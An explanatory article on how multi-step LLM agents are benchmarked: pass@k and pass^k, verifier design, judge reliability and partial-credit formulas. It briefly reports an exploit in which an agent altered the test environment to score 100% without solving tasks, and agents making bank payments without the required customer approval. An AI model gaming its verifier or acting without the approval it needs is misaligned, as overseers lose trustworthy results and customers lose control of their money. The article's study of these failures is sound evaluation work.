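# Measuring multi-step task completion in LLM agents: step-completion rates, test-case difficulty and run-to-run noise

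## Agents, steps, test cases and runs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An agent is a large language model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer, clicking through a website or changing records in a database. Much of the work people want from agents takes many operations in sequence. To file an expense claim, an agent has to find the receipt, copy the right amount into a form and submit it, and it can do most of this correctly and still leave the claim unfiled. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a procedure for checking the results. The score is usually a percentage, and its meaning depends on what the benchmark counts as a piece of work and how many times the agent ran.

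### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a model to carry out a user's request. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, facts about the machine and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which reads and writes text in short units called tokens. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

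The text that the model receives on each pass is its context, and it grows with every tool result. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one pass. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, so Codex uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, keeps the history and enforces limits, such as a maximum number of calls. An agent is the model and the harness together, and the choice of harness can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two harnesses on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects. With the same sampling settings, the model resolved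 an average of 63.5% of the issues in a minimal harness they wrote themselves and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym.

A score published under a model's name alone is therefore incomplete. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores differed by about ten points on the same benchmark and nominally the same model. The reports had used different harnesses. They graded how fully benchmark papers describe their evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four older benchmarks without tools averaged 0.66. One person did all the grading in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight. But it is easy to check that none of the eight agent papers gave a fixed identifier for the software environment in which its agents ran.

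### Test cases, verifiers and runs

A test case is one task of a benchmark, with its instruction, its starting state and its checks. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, wrote 300 of them for 20 websites that they host themselves, modelled on services such as Slack and Google Drive. One case, on a file-storage site, has four checks:

- the agent viewed the chat history of a certain project;
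- it typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file;
- the file states that the client meeting has moved to next Thursday;
- the file exists in the site's directory.

The agent succeeds at the case only if all four checks pass. The benchmark restores the sites to a saved starting state before each task. Kerboua and colleagues point out that its predecessor, WebArena, did not do this, so an agent's edits during one task could carry over and interfere with the next.

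The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the work. Many verifiers inspect the result itself, because the agent's own account of it may be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to agents that do customer service for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, the verifier compares the database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's replies for any required information. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

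A run is one attempt by one agent at one test case, and a full run is one attempt at every case in the benchmark. A trajectory is the complete record of a run, with the model's output, tool calls and tool results in order. Compaction may remove an early tool result from the context, but the result stays in the trajectory. Terms vary between publications. Anthropic, for example, calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript", and reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that provides the tasks and grades the attempts.

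### What counts as a step

Writers on agents use "step" for pieces of work of very different sizes. Often they mean a single action, either one model reply or one tool call. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, uses the word this way when it limits agents to 150, 300 or 500 steps.

The same benchmark scores each task against checkpoints, which are separately checked parts of the required result. Tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, or about twelve per checkpoint. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests how well web agents organize and present what they have found, instead uses "step" for a check. It calls its smallest checks "evaluation steps" and groups them into checkpoints. A "500-step task" could therefore mean a task with 500 mouse clicks or one with 500 requirements.

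A step can also be a complete request in a chain of requests. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), an agent working in a copy of Gmail has to create a label, then rename it, then apply the renamed label to a particular email. Each request has its own verifier and its own limit on actions. The browser is not reset between requests, so each one starts from the state the agent's earlier work left. Any one of these requests could serve as a whole test case in another benchmark. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) uses its subtasks both as standalone tasks and as links in chains of up to 20, but it gives the agent one compressed goal for the whole chain instead of a separate request for each link. Clean, successful runs on 20-link chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per link.

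From here on, a step is a unit of required work within a test case that the verifier checks separately, and an action is a single tool call or model reply. The checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* are steps. The three Gmail requests are also steps if the whole chain is the test case.

Steps are counted in checks rather than actions because a percentage needs a fixed denominator. The benchmark's designers set the number of checks in each case, so it is the same for every agent. The number of actions depends on the agent. One that sends several clicks in a single call takes fewer actions than one that sends them singly, and an agent may take hundreds of actions without completing anything.

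### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completed every step of the test case. For one full run, it is the share of test cases the agent solved. For several full runs of the same benchmark, it is the average of their scores.

Two other measures describe what happens when an agent tries the same case more than once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over the cases. It suits work where someone can recognize a good result and discard the rest, such as writing a program that comes with tests. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, also averaged over the cases. Yao and colleagues introduced it for jobs like customer service, where each failure reaches a customer. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only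 about 25%.

Pass@k can be measured directly by making k attempts at each case and checking whether any succeeds, as Kulal and colleagues did for generated programs in 2019. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that the result can vary a lot between measurements. They instead generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and used the number of correct programs to calculate how likely a smaller batch was to include a correct one.

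The calculation is a matter of counting. Suppose an agent makes m runs at a case and c of them succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(m, k) ways to pick k of the m runs. In C(m−c, k) of them every chosen run is a failure, and in C(c, k) of them every chosen run is a success. For one case, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

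pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The benchmark's figure is the average of these values over its cases. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/m, so pass@1 and pass^1 both equal the success rate. The number of runs m must be at least k. If the runs are independent and the agent's chance of success stays the same, both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

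### A worked example

The calculations that follow use the invented results below. One agent attempted each of five test cases four times, and each entry under a run is the number of steps the agent completed.

| Case | Steps in the case | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
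| D | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 runs (50%). It solved four of the five cases (80%) in the first full run and two (40%) in each of the other three.

Take k = 2 and case C, where two of the four runs succeeded. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four. One of the six pairs consists of the two failures, so pass@2 for this case is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6. One pair consists of the two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6. The same count for every case gives:

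| Case | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7% | 33.3% |

With k = 4, there is only one way to pick the runs, so pass@4 is the share of cases the agent solved at least once (80%), and pass^4 is the share it solved every time (20%).

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate p of each case into 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an unlucky set of runs lowers the result by more than an equally lucky set raises it, and the estimate is too low on average. For these five cases it gives a pass@2 of 62.5%, while the unbiased estimate is 66.7%. The corresponding formula for pass^k, p^k, is too high on average. Here it gives a pass^2 of 37.5%, while the unbiased estimate is 33.3%.

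A larger error comes from putting the average of the whole benchmark into the formula. Anthropic explains pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, whose chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. That is correct for a single case or for equally hard cases, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard ones. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.4% for the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness. If it had had that chance on every issue, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and about 0.5% of them all five times. The measured pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. The agent must have had almost no chance of solving many of the issues, and been almost certain to solve a fair number of others.

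For the same reason, pass@k does not necessarily approach 100% as k grows, and pass^k does not necessarily approach zero, although Anthropic describes both as happening by k = 10. If the agent in the example never solves case E and never fails case A, its pass@k will stay at or below 80% and its pass^k at or above 20%, however large k is.

The success rate of 50% does not measure how much of the work the agent completed. Its second run at case D completed six of eight steps and its second run at case E completed one of ten, but both count as failures. In practice, the success rate can be much lower than the partial score. The best agent that *OSWorld 2.0* reported in June 2026 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%.

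The 50% also doesn't show which cases make the score change between full runs. The agent always solved A and never solved E, so all the change came from B, C and D. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that it matters to users whether an agent fails consistently. If it always fails at the same tasks, people can do those themselves, but they can't divide the work this way if it fails just as often and unpredictably.

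It is also unclear how much the number would change on a rerun. The same agent scored 80% in the first full run and 40% in the second on the same five cases, so a researcher who did only one run could have reported either result.

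## Deciding whether a step was completed

The counts in the worked example are only as accurate as the verifier that produced them. A verifier can compare the state of the environment with the required state, match the agent's actions against a reference sequence, or use a language model to judge the run against a written criterion. Many benchmarks combine these methods because each produces different errors.

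### State checks, action matching and model judges

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book her on flight 12 on 4 May with one checked bag, pay with her voucher and email the confirmation to her assistant. The benchmark's designer divides this into four steps and lists the tool calls a typical agent would make. The agent instead copies the customer's April booking, which already includes a bag, and changes the flight and date.

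| Step | Required state | Reference action | What the agent did | State check | Action match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reservation on flight 12, 4 May | Create booking | Copied and edited the April booking | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | One bag in the reservation | Add bag | Nothing, as the copy had a bag | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Voucher charged with the fare | Pay with voucher | Paid with voucher | Pass | Pass |
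| 4 | Confirmation in the assistant's inbox | Send confirmation | Sent confirmation | Pass | Pass |

The customer has what she asked for, and all four steps count as completed under the state check. Only two count under action matching, because the agent never made a call to create a booking or add a bag. The designer could accept the shortcut as a second reference sequence, but would also have to foresee every other valid route.

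Some requirements can't be checked from the final state. If the agent must get the customer's agreement to the price before charging the voucher, the database ends up the same whether or not it asked. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks in two simulated banks, includes many requirements like this. In one task, the agent must ask how much a customer needs for payroll before splitting the proceeds of a truck sale between the customer's operating account and credit line. The answer is $6,000, but an agent that posts that amount without asking fails. On nine tasks that required approval for a payment, 41 of the 255 runs that made the payment did so without approval or paid an amount other than the one approved.

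A state check can also cover too little of the state. Another Bank-World task has the agent divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 of 32 runs, the payments totaled $40,000 but one partner received $165 too much. A check on the total would pass these runs, so the benchmark checks each partner's payment.

The trajectory doesn't prove that anything happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports changing the records without doing so, and the grader uses that report as evidence. An agent's own messages are even weaker evidence. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, therefore judges a requirement by the state whenever the state is relevant, and uses the trajectory only for what the state can't show.

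A model judge reads a written criterion and the evidence from a run, then decides whether the agent met the criterion. It can recognize the copied booking as valid, and it can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether a summary is accurate. But it can misapply simple rules. Zhang and colleagues tested the model judge that grades all 500 tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6% off on 40. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks, and on 72 it gave two different verdicts on identical input.

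Kerboua and colleagues use all three methods in WebArena-Pro. When a check has one unambiguous right result, such as an exact name in the answer, code alone decides whether it passes. Otherwise, the verifier first queries the site's database or searches the answer for required text, then looks for patterns in the agent's actions and the addresses it visited, and finally asks a model judge. The check passes as soon as one method passes it. An agent that took an unforeseen route can therefore still pass, but an extra method can only turn failures into passes, so any new errors it adds are false passes. Zhang and colleagues' rule is stricter because nothing in the trajectory can overturn a failed state check.

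### Prerequisites, order and undone work

In WebArena-Pro, the checks of a test case form a directed graph without cycles, where an arrow from one check to another means that the first is a prerequisite of the second. If the agent fails a check, every check that depends on it also counts as failed.

In the booking example, adding the bag, paying and sending the confirmation would all depend on the reservation. If the agent booked flight 21 instead of flight 12 and then completed the other three steps, it would score three out of four under independent checks that looked only for a bag, a payment and an email, but zero under the dependency graph. The run fails either way, so the graph changes only the completion percentage.

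The graph fairly represents what the customer received, since a confirmation for the wrong flight is worthless to her. It is less useful for measuring what the agent can do, because an agent that books the wrong flight gets the same zero as one that did nothing, even if it can add bags, pay and send emails. The score also depends on where the designer drew the arrows, so completion percentages from two benchmarks may differ even if the agents did equally well.

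A dependency of this kind doesn't by itself check the order of events, so a check that only requires an approval will pass even if the approval came after the payment. Bank-World also compares the times. Rupawalla tested this with constructed runs of a lending task, and the verifier failed those in which the approval or a required certificate came only after the agent had drawn the money.

The verifier also has to deal with work that the agent completes and later undoes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, recompute progress after every action. For a case with n steps, let zᵢ(t) be 1 if step i is complete after action t, and 0 otherwise. Progress is then:

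P(t) = (z₁(t) + … + zₙ(t)) / n

P(t) falls if the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a state it needed to keep. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that an agent can't undo a completed milestone. In effect, it replaces each zᵢ(t) with its highest value so far, so progress never falls. If the agent completes the whole booking and then switches to a fare without a bag, progress stays at 100% under this rule but drops to 75% under Gan and colleagues' formula.

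Permanent credit makes sense for events, such as having read a message, because nothing the agent does later can make them untrue. Adding a bag to a reservation should instead be judged by the final state, because that is what the customer cares about. If the recomputed curve reaches 100% and the verifier still fails the run, either the agent spoiled its own work or the verifier made a mistake. Gan and colleagues tell these apart by checking whether the completed state lasted and whether the agent gave the required final answer.

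### How well models judge agents' work

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, measured how accurately models judge single actions. They collected 1,000 trajectories by running agents built on five models on 200 tasks, which included web research and customer service. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 actions:

- +1 if the action was correct and moved the task forward;
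- 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, such as opening a valid address that returned an error;
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

After a mistake, every later action that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to an unrelated part of the task. This rule resembles the prerequisite graph, except that the agent can recover from a mistake.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same actions. Agreement with the experts ranged from 35.3% of actions for a small Llama model to 81.6% for Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning. The models did worse at finding the first mistake in a run. Gemini found it, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. The strongest models tended to give +1 too often and had the most trouble with actions the experts had labelled 0.

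The experts' own labels matched on 89.1% of actions before they discussed their differences. They had seen labels suggested by three models, which could have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without these suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84% of actions. The best judge was thus only a few points below the agreement between people on single actions.

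Even perfect action labels wouldn't measure task completion. In failed runs, between 26% and 64% of the actions were correct, depending on the benchmark. The agent with the lowest success rate had a relatively high share of correct actions because it often gave up early and had less time to make mistakes.

Judging whether an agent met a specific criterion seems easier. Kerboua and colleagues compared three possible judges for WebArena-Pro with human annotators on 300 trajectories, and the judges agreed with the humans on 89.5% to 90.6% of the checks. They chose the cheapest, Qwen 3.6 27B. Its agreement with the humans ranged from 83.1% on two agents' runs to 96.9% on another's. A judge that is less accurate for some agents than for others can distort a comparison between them even if its average accuracy is high.

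Bank-World shows how little disagreement it takes to change a ranking. Rupawalla tested four agents on 25 tasks in which they received a single assignment and 25 in which they also talked with a simulated bank employee, with eight runs per task. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the criteria that code could not check, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same saved runs. The verifier converts the results of each run into a reward between 0 and 1, which includes partial credit but falls to 0 if the agent fails any mandatory requirement. On the conversational tasks, the mean rewards were:

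| Agent | Judged by GPT-6.1 Sol | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 |

The two judges agreed on 96.4% of the criteria, but switching between them moved the lead from Opus to Gemini. A few disagreements can matter this much partly because of the rule on mandatory requirements, under which a single changed verdict can move a run's score from 0 to nearly 1. Both judges were also among the models being tested, but neither came first on these tasks when it was the judge.

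With Sol as the judge, Opus's lead over Gemini was weak, since their 95% confidence intervals (0.391 to 0.682 for Opus and 0.387 to 0.631 for Gemini) overlap almost completely. Both judges gave Opus the highest success rate, and both gave Sol the highest mean reward on the single-assignment tasks. This agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because the software shortened the records of 780 of the 800 conversational runs to fit a size limit before either judge saw them, so both could have missed the same evidence.

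### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a verdict that accepts work the agent did not do correctly, and a false failure is one that rejects correct work. Researchers look for these two errors in different ways.

To find false passes, Zhang and colleagues ran official verifiers on attempts they already knew to be correct or incorrect. For τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, they started with each task's reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. They then made near misses by leaving out one action or slightly changing one value, and harmless variants by adding something like an extra lookup. For the flight booking, a reservation without the bag would be a near miss, and looking up the baggage rules first would be a harmless variant.

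The test covered 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 of them, the verifier failed the idle agent but passed at least one near miss, and it rejected only about half of the near misses on these tasks. On another 23, the idle agent got full marks because the correct response was to leave the database alone and the verifier had nothing else to check.

The other approach is to review runs that the verifier marked as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 such runs from five web and desktop benchmarks. Two models labelled every run, and people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the others. In 16 of the 150 runs, the agent had done the task correctly. One of these agents had listed exactly the five book recommendations that the task called for. Another seven runs failed because the task was broken.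 One such task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The makers of *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, similarly had each task's contributor explain why the agent failed, and then checked the explanations against the trajectories. The main counts from these audits are:

| Benchmark | Auditors | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Zhang and colleagues | 33 of 146 tasks passed a near miss, and 23 more gave full marks for doing nothing |
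| Agents' Last Exam (professional computer work) | Zhang and colleagues | 27 of 82 tasks passed wrong work or failed correct work |
| DeepSWE (programming) | Zhang and colleagues | 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a solution with a block of changes missing |
| Five web and desktop benchmarks | Dong and colleagues | 16 of 150 failures were false, and 7 more came from broken tasks |
| WebArena-Lite | Gan and colleagues | 47 of 468 failures were false |
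| *FrontierPhysics* | Its makers | 9 of 168 runs failed wrongly |

Some rows count tasks with faulty verifiers, while others count false failures in real runs. A faulty verifier may still give the right verdict on most real runs, because agents may never produce the particular wrong answer that it accepts. Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both found that around one in ten reported failures was false, although Dong and colleagues found no false failures among 24 runs on WorkArena, whose verifier checks specific database records.

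It isn't clear whether verifiers are more often too lenient or too strict. Zhang and colleagues found mostly lenient verifiers. On Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 suspected defects that survived a second review made the verifier too lenient, and 29 made it too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has agents rebuild old scientific software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 caused false failures and two caused false passes. One of the two false-pass defects was serious. On a task meant to test fluid simulation, the verifier gave full marks to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the instructions instead of simulating anything.

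An audit of only the failed runs can't find false passes. Gan and colleagues' corrections could therefore only raise scores, and the corrected scores are too high if the verifier also passed runs that should have failed.

Their corrections still show that false failures can change a comparison. They ran GPT-5.5 with a memory aid on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, once with a limit of 15 actions per task and once with a limit of 25. According to the automatic verifier, the agent solved 49 tasks with the 15-action limit and 43 with the 25-action limit. After human review, the figures were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent harm from allowing more actions came from verifier errors.

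Programming benchmarks have had both problems. SWE-bench and its successors take many of their tests from the code changes with which developers originally fixed each issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix this by having three experts review every problem. OpenAI later audited 138 of the remaining problems, found some tests that were too narrow and others that were too wide, and explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* why it dropped the benchmark. The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on this benchmark and two others without solving any tasks, because the verifier ran its tests in an environment that the agent could alter.

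A verifier can also run every check correctly and still pass unacceptable work, because the benchmark doesn't check everything the job requires. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates these two problems. Outcome validity means that the verifier passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. Task validity means that success requires the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

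METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human review in August 2025. In its *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions in detail, including four that had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge into the project as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

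Four submissions is a very small sample, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed some of these limitations by asking maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to get feedback and revise their code, as a human developer normally would.

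## Turning completed steps into a score

After the verifier has judged every step, the benchmark's designers must choose how to combine the verdicts into a score. In the worked example, this choice alone changes the score by 22 points.

### Averaging over cases or over steps

A run's completion percentage is the number of steps the agent completed divided by the number of steps in the case, and a case's is the average over its runs. For example, the agent completed six of the eight steps (75%) in its second run of case D. Over all four runs it completed 23 of 32, so case D scores 71.9%.

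There are two common ways to get from cases to a whole benchmark. Write qᵢ for the completion percentage of case i, nᵢ for its number of steps and N for the number of cases. If every case has the same number of runs:

average over cases = (q₁ + … + q_N) / N

average over steps = (n₁q₁ + … + n_N q_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N)

Averaging over steps is the same as pooling the steps of all cases and asking what share the agent completed. It gives long cases more weight:

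| Case | Steps completed in four runs | Completion percentage | Weight when averaging over cases | Weight when averaging over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 90% | 20% | 15.6% |
| C | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 15.6% |
| D | 23 of 32 | 71.9% | 20% | 25% |
| E | 8 of 40 | 20% | 20% | 31.3% |

The average over cases is 72.4%. The average over steps is 81/128, or 63.3%. The success rate, as before, is 50%.

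The two averages differ because the agent did worst on the longest case. The average over steps minus the average over cases equals the covariance between case length and completion rate divided by the mean length, so the two averages would agree if length and completion were uncorrelated. Here the covariance is −0.58 and the mean length is 6.4 steps, which gives a difference of −9.1 points.

The success rate is lower still because it gives no credit for failed runs. The agent failed half of its runs but completed an average of 44.75% of the steps in them. If s is the success rate and f is the average completion percentage of the failed runs, then:

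average over cases = s + (1 − s) · f

With s = 0.5 and f = 0.4475, this gives 72.4% again.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. In a randomly picked run of a randomly picked case, the agent completes 72.4% of the steps on average. A randomly picked step has a 63.3% chance of being complete, and a randomly picked run has a 50% chance of having produced everything the user wanted.

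Averaging over cases makes sense if each case stands for one job that a user might bring. Pooling makes sense if the steps are similar amounts of work, such as records to update, but one long case can dominate the result. For example, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* reports that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, failed 124 of its pooled checks on document and slide structure in the KNOWS benchmark. Of these failures, 84 came from a single task, on which Comet produced a presentation without the requested slide structure.

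When crashes leave some cases with fewer runs than others, averaging all the remaining runs together gives the most weight to the cases that crashed least. Researchers can avoid this by averaging within each case first, then across cases.

### Progress rates, points and bonuses

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a progress rate for agents in nine environments, including simulated households, text games and websites. They divided most tasks into subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Let f(sᵢ, gⱼ) be 1 if the state after action i matches subgoal j, and 0 otherwise. With K subgoals, progress after action t is:

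r(t) = the highest value, over all i from 0 to t, of [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K

Ma and colleagues score progress as the highest percentage of steps the agent has had complete at any one time so far, so the score never falls. This differs slightly from the permanent credit that Chong and colleagues give for each milestone. Suppose an agent completes one of two steps, then undoes it while completing the other. It scores 50% under Ma and colleagues' formula, because it never had both steps complete at once, but 100% with permanent credit. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues measure how closely the current table matches the correct one instead of counting completed steps.

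To test the progress rate, four members of the team rated 60 trajectories from each of eight environments as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% complete, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 in every environment. The formula therefore matches these raters' judgment of progress, although they had also helped to design the benchmark.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted to reward partial work but still strongly favour finished work. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each step carries points according to its importance. The score for a run is:

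score = 0.5 · (points earned / points available) + 0.5 · F

F is 1 if the agent completed every step, and 0 otherwise. If the steps of case D are weighted equally, a run that completes six of the eight scores 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. A run that completes seven scores 43.75%, and one that completes all eight scores 100%. The step that finishes the case adds 56.25 percentage points, and every other step adds 6.25. For the five example cases, the formula gives 61.2% instead of 72.4%.

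The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Since the score is halfway between the share of points earned and the success rate, the agent must have earned about 48.3% of the points. This last figure is the one comparable to an ordinary completion percentage from another benchmark.

The combined score is also ambiguous on its own. An agent that finishes 40% of its tasks and earns no points on the rest scores 40%, and so does one that earns 80% of the points on every task but finishes none. Publishing the success rate as well, as Xu and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity.

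Points are a form of weighting. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, write the general formula for a case whose steps have scores sᵢ between 0 and 1 and weights wᵢ:

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the flight-booking example, a designer might give the reservation 5 points, the bag and the payment 2 each, and the confirmation email 1. An agent that forgot only the email would then score 90% instead of 75%. This seems closer to how the customer would judge the result, but someone has to choose the weights, and different weights give different scores.

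When an agent attempts each case several times, designers also have to choose how to combine the runs. Chong and colleagues object that pass@k counts everything short of success as failure. They propose MaxProgressRate@k, which takes the highest progress at the end of any of the k runs for each case, then averages these values over the cases. In the example, the best of four runs completed every step in cases A to D and three of ten steps in case E, so MaxProgressRate@4 is 86%, compared with a pass@4 of 80%.

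### Grouping steps into checkpoints

Each of the 110 tasks in KNOWS ends in a document, spreadsheet or slideshow. A task has an average of 24.6 steps, grouped into an average of 5.9 checkpoints. In one task, the agent prepares slides on the history of video games for a class of 12-year-olds. The checkpoints cover the title slide (six steps), the content slides (eight), the summary slide (four) and the images (four).

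Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and the agent gets kⱼ of the Sⱼ steps in checkpoint j right. Besides the success rate, the benchmark has three measures of partial success:

- Average successful checkpoints: the share of checkpoints in which every step is right.
- Average checkpoint fraction: (k₁/S₁ + … + k_C/S_C) / C.
- Step fraction: (k₁ + … + k_C) / (S₁ + … + S_C).

The step fraction is the completion percentage defined above. The average checkpoint fraction gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a step counts for more if its checkpoint has fewer steps. In the video-game task, this makes a step on the summary slide worth 1/16 of the score and a step on the content slides worth 1/32, whereas each is worth 1/22 under the step fraction.

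*The Hard Part Comes After Search* presents these three measures as running from strictest to loosest. That order doesn't always hold, as three invented tasks with two checkpoints each show:

| Steps right in each checkpoint | Success | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2, 4 of 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 2, 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
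| 1 of 1, 0 of 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the step fraction, supposedly the loosest measure, is lower than the checkpoint fraction because the agent did better on the small checkpoint. In the bottom row, it is even lower than the share of successful checkpoints. The success rate can never exceed the share of successful checkpoints, which can never exceed the checkpoint fraction. The step fraction can't be lower than the success rate, but it can be above or below the other two measures.

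This also happens with real agents. In the overall results, all seven configurations had a higher checkpoint fraction than step fraction. Comet, which did best, scored 2.7% for success, 35.4% for successful checkpoints, 70.0% for the checkpoint fraction and 64.7% for the step fraction. A report could accurately give its score as 2.7% or 70.0% depending on the formula, so a partial score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

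### When partial scores and success rates disagree

Partial scores and success rates can rank agents differently. Lai and colleagues tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks in which some of the work already existed but was incomplete, outdated or contradictory. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest partial score (82.4%) but the fourth-highest success rate (40.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate (45.3%) but the fifth-highest partial score (78.7%). If successful runs earned full marks, then by the formula above GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 70% on the tasks it failed, and Opus about 61%.

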